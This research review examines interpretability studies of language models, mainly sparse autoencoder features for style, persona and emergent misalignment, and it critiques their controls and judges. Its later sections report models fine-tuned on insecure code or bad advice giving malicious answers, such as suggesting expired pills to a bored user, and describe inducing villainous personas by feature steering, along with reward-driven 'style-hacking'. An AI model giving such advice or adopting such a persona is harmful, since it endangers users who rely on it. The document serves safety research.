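Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used interventions to study what a model learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They kept the weights of two Gemma 2 chat models fixed and trained a small adapter that reads the activation at one layer and sets how much to raise or lower each SAE feature. They trained it to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Since the adapter can act only through features, the researchers could see which ones it used.

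A language model sorted the features by their labels. "Style" features covered formatting, lists and punctuation, while "alignment" features covered ethics, safety and honesty. The researchers then cancelled the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the loss:

| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
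| changes to alignment features cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| changes to style features cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| both cancelled | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, cancelling the style changes did about 37 times as much damage per feature as cancelling the alignment changes. In the larger model, it did nearly 6 times as much. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the training rewards presentation as a stand-in for quality, which they call "style-hacking".

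The evidence is much stronger for the smaller model, where cancelling the style changes undid 58% of the improvement in loss. In the larger model, cancelling them undid 21%. More than half of the improvement remained with both categories cancelled, so most of it came from features in neither category. Cancelling both raised the larger model's loss by 1.64, compared with a total of 0.96 when each was cancelled separately. The categories seem to compensate for each other, so testing either one alone understates its importance.

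The larger model didn't need the style features. When the researchers trained a new adapter that couldn't use them, the loss was 2.62, almost as low as with the original adapter. In the smaller model, it was 3.90. Ablating a feature after training shows whether the adapter relies on it, but not whether the adapter could have learned to do without it.

The experiment also lacks a control with random features that the adapter changed by similar amounts. The adapter used style features far more than the original model did, and alignment features less, so cancelling the style changes undoes a larger change. The categories depend on automatic labels, and agreement between the automatic sorting and human annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

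A bigger doubt comes from a fluency check in which another language model judged comparisons. The 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2% after training, and recovered only to 5.6% when the adapter couldn't use style features. The loss is computed on answers already in the dataset, so it can improve even when the model's own writing gets much worse. The study is therefore good evidence that changing style features lowers this loss, but weaker evidence about preference training after which the model can still write.

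A researcher could train the same kind of adapter on the *Meditations*, then cancel its changes to archaic features and to Stoic features separately to see which cancellation worsens predictions more. This test would miss any new feature that ordinary fine-tuning might create, because the dictionary is fixed.

### Removing "gender" by removing words

Even a successful ablation may not mean that the features represent a concept. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors using a small language model's activations on their biographies. In the training data, gender perfectly predicted profession, just as Stoicism and archaic English occur together in an old translation of Marcus. On data without this link, the classifier was only 63% accurate. They then found the features that most affected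 the classifier, ablated those that seemed to be about gender, and trained it further. Its accuracy rose to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

A later re-analysis examined which of the 55 ablated features were responsible. Ten of them came from an SAE on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before the first layer. At that point nothing has mixed in any context, so these features can only track individual tokens such as "she". The re-analysis also tried deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier, with no SAE at all. The ablation figures here are from before any further training:

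| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ablate all 55 features | 88.5% | 76% |
| ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| ablate only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| delete gendered words, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

So ten token features accounted for most of the effect, especially for the group that the classifier handled worst. Deleting the words gave an even better result, but at a more favourable layer. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, it gave 86.5%. The conclusion of the re-analysis is that the task is too easy to test SHIFT, not that the method is bad.

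The same comparison would be useful for a supposed Stoicism feature. If ablating it makes the model give less Stoic advice, the researcher should check whether suppressing a short list of words such as "virtue" and "soul" has the same effect.

The Spurious Correlation Removal score in SAEBench, a standard set of tests, measures how well an SAE removes such unwanted correlations, but it may not be reliable either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the score failed several checks at its usual settings and recommended against using it to evaluate SAEs.

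### Literary style, first-person voice and emotion

Presa and de Oliveira looked directly for features that control how a model writes fiction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B 60 scenes, each with three alternative instructions: narrate freely, avoid clichés, or "show, don't tell", which means conveying emotion through bodies and objects without naming it. In each model, one feature stood out as more active under "show, don't tell" than under free narration.

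Steering with the feature changed how a scene was written but mostly kept its subject. When Gemma wrote about a couple breaking up over dinner, the steered version began "The clink of silverware against bone china" and continued with short, concrete details. But the unsteered version also opened with concrete images, and the evidence for this effect is mainly selected samples. Counting emotion words in all the steered and unsteered scenes would make the claim easier to check. At higher strengths, the Llama feature produced something like academic prose.

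Steering the Llama feature also affected the model's answers about its inner experience, producing lines such as "my body is a story being read". The same feature can look like a style feature or part of a persona, depending on whether the prompt is a scene or a question about the model. An intervention on Marcus should therefore use several kinds of prompt, including some on which the emperor would have no obvious opinion.

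Both models have a group of 11 features for first-person voices. Presa and de Oliveira found one of these by comparing phrases like "As a language model, I" with phrases like "I felt the cold", which differ in topic as well as in speaker. Amplifying the feature in Llama made the model present itself more strongly as an AI assistant, but suppressing it at ten strengths didn't stop the model from denying that it has feelings. They infer that more than one part of the model supports the denial. When they suppressed this feature and amplified another one for a reverent, grateful voice, one of 25 replies was lyrical first-person writing with no opening disclaimer. Nine passed a looser test that allowed disclaimers.

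The researchers also looked for features that make a model express each of 27 emotions, and report success with all 27 in Llama and 23 in Gemma. Most emotions needed only one feature, but joy in Llama required the reverent voice and excitement features together, and adoration required the reverent voice, romance and "show, don't tell" features. A search for a single joy feature would have found nothing, even though the model can express joy. Some literary techniques may also depend on several features. The researchers found a feature for defamiliarisation, which makes familiar things seem strange, but none for free indirect discourse, which blends a character's thoughts into the narration.

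These successes warrant some caution. The researchers tried several strengths, features and combinations, and each result comes from two to seven random seeds. They calculate that judges guessing at random would almost never produce so many successes, but the "confusion" results show that judges don't guess at random on broken text. Random features are therefore a better baseline, though each test included only two.

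The study also shows that a feature's word list is a poor predictor of its effect. One feature's list was full of words like "comedy" and "comedian", and a language model rated the list 10 out of 10 for matching the feature's emotion, but steering with the feature produced embarrassment in two of three samples. Another feature, whose list included words like "atmospheric" and "impact", scored only 7 but produced awe every time.

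### Do readable features steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this on a larger scale, with 90 SAEs trained on three models. It measured how well a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts activate that feature, and how well each SAE's features steered on AxBench. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features per token, but it disappeared or turned slightly negative for those with more than 500.

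The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, although the maximum is 2. They report that readability and steering were no longer linked after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07.

But that correlation is with the percentage improvement, not with the final score. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2, both improve by 100%, but the first still steers twice as well. The result shows only that readable SAEs don't benefit more from selection.

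The selection method could also miss a style feature. Its measure averages the log-probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

If steering lowers the probability of "you" from 60% to 30% and raises that of "thou" from 30% to 60%, the sum still contains the same probabilities, so $C_k$ does not change. Measuring the probabilities of particular words would be better for studying an author's style.

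How active a feature is may be an even worse guide to its effect than a readable label. Xie found that many of the features ranked highest for following an instruction captured punctuation. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected 300 features in each of several models because they were active more often on task prompts than on neutral text, then tested whether amplifying each one changed the output by at least a set amount. The number that passed was 75 or 100 in Gemma 2, depending on the model and layer, 113 in Qwen3-8B, and all 300 in Llama 3.1 8B. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) explains the general problem by distinguishing features that mainly reflect the input from features that mainly affect the output.

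Better labels may close some of the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. For several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as a LoRA adapter, though less well than asking the model to mention the topic. Steering still worked well without the step that screened features for their effect on the output, and the number of active features per token made little difference, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had found.

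Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best steering strength for each feature, while the original AxBench comparison used one strength for all features, so part of the improvement may come from tuning. Their labels are also all topics. Posts on one forum have different subjects but a broadly similar style, so a feature that separates them is unlikely to be tracking style. A comparable test for an author's style would use texts with the same content but different wording, each tagged by register.

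## Persona features in models trained on harmful advice

A persona feature should stay active when the speaker changes the subject. The *Meditations* is a poor text for testing this because Marcus Aurelius keeps returning to the same few themes. Researchers have learned more from models that were trained on bad advice about one subject and then behaved badly on many others.

### Emergent misalignment

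Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and no explanation. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave malicious or harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. They call this emergent misalignment. One tuned model suggested that a bored user try expired pills from the medicine cabinet.

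The subject of the training data can't explain such answers, and one control suggests that the text of the training responses can't either. Betley and colleagues made a second dataset with the same insecure code, but in which the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. Training on this dataset didn't produce similar misalignment. They infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its messages.

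*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result without any fine-tuning. The researchers put the same harmful answers into a prompt either as examples of the assistant's own behaviour or as evidence about a third party. Presenting them as the assistant's own behaviour raised misalignment on unrelated questions by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 for sports advice. Both comparisons attribute the same words to a different speaker, as the third-person rewrite of Marcus does.

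The requested answer format still has some influence. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when prompted to answer in a code format similar to its training data, such as Python or JSON.

### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They then applied an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base model, to GPT-4o before and after each fine-tuning.

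They ran both versions on 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour, such as asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The most effective of these, which had ranked tenth by rise in activation, they named the "toxic persona" feature.

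On questions such as one about ruling the world, the toxic persona feature became more active whichever subject the bad advice in training was about. A feature for a single subject, such as car maintenance, would have no reason to do this. The increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from those trained on correct advice or secure code. A constant shift on all text could also raise a feature on new subjects, but it wouldn't explain why the top features separated the models better on these prompts than on unrelated everyday instructions. However, many of the prompts concern danger, power or unethical schemes, so a feature for wrongdoing as a topic might respond to them too.

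OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, quotes three of the passages that activate the feature most. In one, German airmen joke about firing on a crowd in a market square; in another, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction plots to trap Harry into marriage; and in the third, a man boasts of a foolproof system for seducing women. In conversations with chatbots, the feature is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

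Steering the original GPT-4o with the feature made it answer like a comic-book villain. When asked to design a religion, it proposed one based on controlling other people. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. This removed almost all of the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but less of it in the model trained on bad legal advice.

### A character, a tone or offensive content?

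All three passages have an unpleasant character, a gloating tone and offensive content, so they can't show which of these the feature tracks. Wang and colleagues argue that it tracks a character, partly because it responds more to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona than to other kinds. Its peak activation distinguished persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93, and from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96.

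This is some evidence that offensive content alone is not the explanation, since other jailbreaks also ask for harmful material. But a prompt counted as a persona jailbreak only if it described a "transgressive" persona in detail. Such prompts are probably longer, which tends to raise the peak activation, and they may contain more offensive instructions. A better comparison would use prompts of equal length and include some that describe a harmless character in detail, such as a cheerful cook.

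Another of the top passages is a news report on an award for the year's worst sexist remarks. The reporter quotes the remarks but clearly doesn't endorse them. By the definition used for the emperor, a persona feature's activation should drop when someone else is quoting him. The toxic persona feature may therefore track bad characters anywhere in a text, whether or not they are narrating it.

The best evidence that the toxic persona feature tracks more than offensive language comes from a test on fixed replies. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the feature and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Steering improved its predictions on every set of wrong advice and worsened them on almost every set of correct advice. The wrong advice is often polite. One answer tells someone who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to take aspirin first. So the feature makes harmful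 advice more likely even when nothing in the wording is toxic.

Tone could still be involved, because the correct and wrong answers differ in more than accuracy. The correct answer about nosebleeds recommends seeing a professional, while the wrong ones dismiss the problem. A feature for breezy overconfidence would also make the wrong answers more likely. Researchers could test this by rewriting the wrong advice cautiously and the correct advice breezily.

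Several of the other nine features have labels that describe a tone, such as sarcasm, understatement and scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. If these models have learned a bad character, that character consists of several features. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise argues for measuring which behaviours change, since a single misalignment rate can hide the differences.

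*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a small experiment that changed only the tone of the training data. A language model added swearing to accurate answers about Wikipedia topics, and two models then screened out rewrites that had introduced hostility or speculation. The researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining answers, about 2,000 in total.

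The tuned model responded as a rude character with opinions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies such as extreme redistribution of wealth, although its training data was factual. The researcher read the 75 answers that an automated judge rated worst and considered only 10 clearly malicious. A model trained on the original, polite answers gave no malicious ones.

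Training on a style can teach a persona because the model already associates the style with a certain kind of person. Training on "thou" and "canst" might bring out a moralising speaker in the same way, even if the training text contained no philosophy. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one person's reading of the answers, and nobody measured features. The swear words could also be changing the text that follows them, as "thou" might in a steered reply. The researcher, megasilverfist, later reported preliminary evidence that misaligned models fall into several clusters with distinct directions.

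The experiment also showed that the automated judge gave harmless answers worse scores for swearing, and still did so to some extent after the researcher instructed it to ignore tone. Most studies of emergent misalignment rely on similar judges, so a feature that only makes a model ruder could appear to make it more harmful.

### The assistant is a persona too

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupré la Tour used the same SAE to find the features that weakened most in GPT-4o. Restoring the most weakened one, which Dupré la Tour calls the "assistant persona" feature, brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

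This persona is hard to distinguish from a register. The web pages that most activate the feature are instructional and explanatory. Strengthening the feature through steering produced answers that another model described as clear, neutral and practical, while weakening it made the answers abstract and whimsical. The best evidence for a persona is that the feature is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, before the reply has any wording. The feature was also more active when the model answered questions as the assistant than as a user, but the model wrote new answers for each role, so the wording changed along with the speaker.

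### Llama, Qwen and the effect of good advice

Arditi and Chen ran a similar search on two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and averaged its activations at the last token before its reply. They then subtracted the original model's average and compared the difference with the directions of 131,072 SAE features. Before the reply, the original and fine-tuned models have processed the same text, so the features can't simply be responding to nasty words in the model's own answer.

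From the 200 closest matches in each model, they picked ten features that seemed relevant to misalignment. The Llama features included one for jailbreaks that ask the model to be evil, one for psychological manipulation and one for requests for nonsense. The Qwen features included two for sarcasm and one for fictional villains such as Sauron.

The prompts were medical questions from the training data, so these measurements don't show that the features respond on other subjects. A later test, which used eight general questions, is more informative. Ablating the ten features at a single layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. The write-up doesn't mention a comparison with ten random features.

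Each feature accounts for very little of what changed. In Llama, the cosine similarities between the ten features and the overall difference range from 0.079 to 0.134. If the ten directions are at right angles, together they account for about 11% of the squared length of the difference. The rest could include more of the bad character, medical vocabulary, answer length and other effects of the training.

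Fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened many of the same features, though less than bad advice did. Arditi and Chen were surprised by the size of this increase. They suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat model strongly suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. In the comments, another researcher suggests that narrow fine-tuning makes a model worse in general, including at behaving as an assistant should.

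Comparing a fine-tuned model only with its original can make an ordinary effect of fine-tuning look like evidence of a villainous persona. The same mistake is possible with a model tuned on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. If the activation of a supposed emperor feature rises after that tuning, it might rise nearly as much after tuning on a cookbook.

Chance in training is a smaller concern here. Arditi and Chen later fine-tuned each model with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 features were the same in all three runs, including all ten of the selected ones. In Qwen, 158 were the same, but these included only five of the selected ten.

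### A control model trained on the same subject

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this problem by changing the baseline. For medicine, law and computer security, they trained one model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers from the same field. They ran both on the 44 prompts from the GPT-4o study. The activation shift of feature $i$ is

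$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{mis} - Z_i^{align}$$

where $Z_i$ is the feature's strength averaged over the tokens of each prompt and then over all the prompts. Suppose a feature's average is 0.2 in the original model, 0.9 after good medical advice and 1.5 after bad advice. Compared with the original model, it rose by 1.3, but 0.7 of that comes from training on medical advice of any kind. The formula gives 0.6, the part specific to bad advice.

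This is a crossed design in which the researchers vary the training data instead of the test texts. For Marcus, researchers could train a second model on a modern translation of the *Meditations*. Subtracting its activations from the first model's would cancel most of the effects of the philosophy and leave those of the archaic wording. They could train a third model on archaic prose about other subjects. Subtracting its activations instead would leave the effects of the philosophy and of Marcus as a speaker.

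The control cancels only what the two datasets share, and good and harmful answers probably also differ in tone, such as in how many warnings they include. In Gemma 2, one of the features that harmful training suppressed is labelled "Polite uncertainty markers". Restoring it in the model trained on bad medical advice cut the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. Judging by its label, this feature tracks style, but it affected the model's behaviour almost as much as any feature for villains.

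### Steering 126 candidate features

Vetter and colleagues used four models and existing SAEs. The harmful answers induced misalignment in all of them, at rates between 16.7% and 35%, while the good answers never produced a rate above 0.42%. Most of the 200 features with the largest shifts had labels unrelated to misalignment, such as conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers picked about 30 features per model whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar themes, then steered the well-behaved models with each one:

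| Model | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Of the 126 features, 25 (about 20%) induced misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Some effects were small, and the weakest feature reached only 4.4%. The paper's summary makes steering look stronger in Llama by comparing it with the 22.9% from medical advice rather than the 27.1% from security advice.

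The most effective feature, which is in Gemma 3, activates on jailbreaks that ask for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant and closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different characters from the same prompt. One demanded to be worshipped, one lectured about gender roles, and one called for collective action. This suggests that these models do not all share a single evil persona.

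To check that the labels had helped, Vetter and colleagues also steered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen with 50 random features each, drawn from the same top 200. The table gives the average of each feature's highest misalignment rate:

| Model | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The overall difference was 3.27 percentage points (p < .001), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.97 to 4.70. The random features are a good baseline because they had also shifted a lot during training, so a large shift can't explain the difference. The researchers tried extra steering strengths on promising features, which gave those features more chances to reach a high rate, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. So the labels carried some information about what the features do, even though four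 out of five features with a suitable label failed.

The size of a feature's shift didn't predict how well steering with it worked, so a large rise after fine-tuning isn't enough to pick out the features that matter. Gemma 2's "Sarcastic Praise" had the fourth or fifth largest shift in every field, but induced a rate of only 10.4%. Gemma 3's "Lethal Force Advocacy" ranked 4,063rd for medicine and was more active in the well-behaved model for security, yet it induced a rate of 12.5%. Nearly all the candidates came from near the top of a ranking, so a correlation could still exist across the whole dictionary.

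Features can also be good at inducing misalignment without being good at removing it. The Gemma 3 feature with the 4.4% rate is labelled as relating to science fiction and AI colonisation. Suppressing it lowered misalignment in the model trained on bad medical advice from 35.0% to 4.2%, slightly more than suppressing the evil-assistant feature did.

Several of the 25 features seem to concern wording. Gemma 3's "Informal Expressive Register" induced a rate of 11.7%, Gemma 2's "Emphatic Discourse Framing" induced 15.0% and Llama's "Irreverent Parody Voice" induced 9.2%. A change of tone may bring out a character who then says harmful things, as happened to some extent in the profanity experiment. The judge may also have penalised the tone itself. Scoring polite paraphrases of the answers would help to check this.

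### Documents and synthetic answers

Vetter and colleagues then asked whether ordinary human writing could teach a model the bad behaviour. They took a million web documents, split equally among 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. For some features, the top documents were mostly about villains or domination. The sarcasm features responded to documents that shared a mocking tone but covered very different topics, as style features should.

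When they fine-tuned a model on the top 1,000 documents for each feature, 21 of the 23 features became more active. To test whether such documents also change behaviour, they took three of the features and turned the documents into two kinds of training data. For the first, Llama wrote a question to match each document, and GPT-4o-mini tidied up the document while preserving its content and tone. For the second, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration and wrote a new question and answer. The researchers also did both with random documents. With 1,000 examples and the higher learning rate, the results were:

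| Training text | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| documents that activate the feature | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| random documents | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| synthetic answers based on activating documents | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| synthetic answers based on random documents | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

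The human-written documents did not reliably induce coherent misalignment, but the synthetic answers did. Content matters within the synthetic answers, because those based on activating documents induced more misalignment than those based on random documents in both models. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). Vetter and colleagues note that this interval is too narrow, because the answers come from only eight questions and one training run per condition.

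Synthetic answers based on documents for Gemma 3's evil-assistant feature also worked in Gemma 2, where the rate reached 10.8%. The rate was 7.1% with answers based on documents for Gemma 2's own feature, for rhetoric that urges people to act. The effect therefore doesn't depend on choosing documents with features from the same model.

The comparison between documents and synthetic answers is less clear, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. After training on the activating documents, only 26.7% of Gemma 2's answers were coherent. Of its coherent answers, 8.6% were misaligned, compared with 7.5% after training on the synthetic answers, so by this measure synthetic text no longer causes more misalignment. In Gemma 3 it still does, at 11.5% against 6.7% for the documents. But even training on random documents made 11.1% of Gemma 2's coherent answers misaligned, so many of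 these misaligned answers may be partly garbled replies that the judge marked as misaligned.

Wang and colleagues found the same problem with human writing in their GPT-4o study. When they trained on human-written answers and code, misalignment appeared mainly when the model had also become incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. Having GPT-4o lightly reword the data reduced both the misalignment and the incoherence, although many of the changes were almost imperceptible. Human-written text may therefore disrupt a chat model because it differs from the model's own way of writing.

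Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content works only in an instruction-response format, but the tidied documents were also answers to questions. The synthetic answers differed from them in wording and in how directly they answered the question. The content may have differed too, since GPT-4o-mini was free to write something new. For example, a survivor's account of a controlling partner might have inspired an answer that recommends control. Testing human-written answers that give the same harmful advice as the synthetic ones would show whether GPT-4o-mini's wording matters.

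The speaker may also have changed, since a web page about a villain describes a character, whereas in a synthetic answer the assistant talks like one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona the model has already learned to the assistant role. That would explain why documents can make a feature more active without making the model behave like the characters in them. It also fits the results for insecure code that the user requested and for harmful answers presented as someone else's.

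Blackwell and Holman also trained their model on documents, in their case a book and its commentary. A feature for Marcus Aurelius could therefore become more active without the model answering everyday questions as him. To test whether the format matters, a researcher could train one copy of the model on passages from the *Meditations* and another on the same claims, in the same archaic wording, written as the assistant's replies to complaints about work and late trains. If only the second copy then answers questions about cooking or football in Marcus's voice, the first has learned to represent him but not to speak as him.
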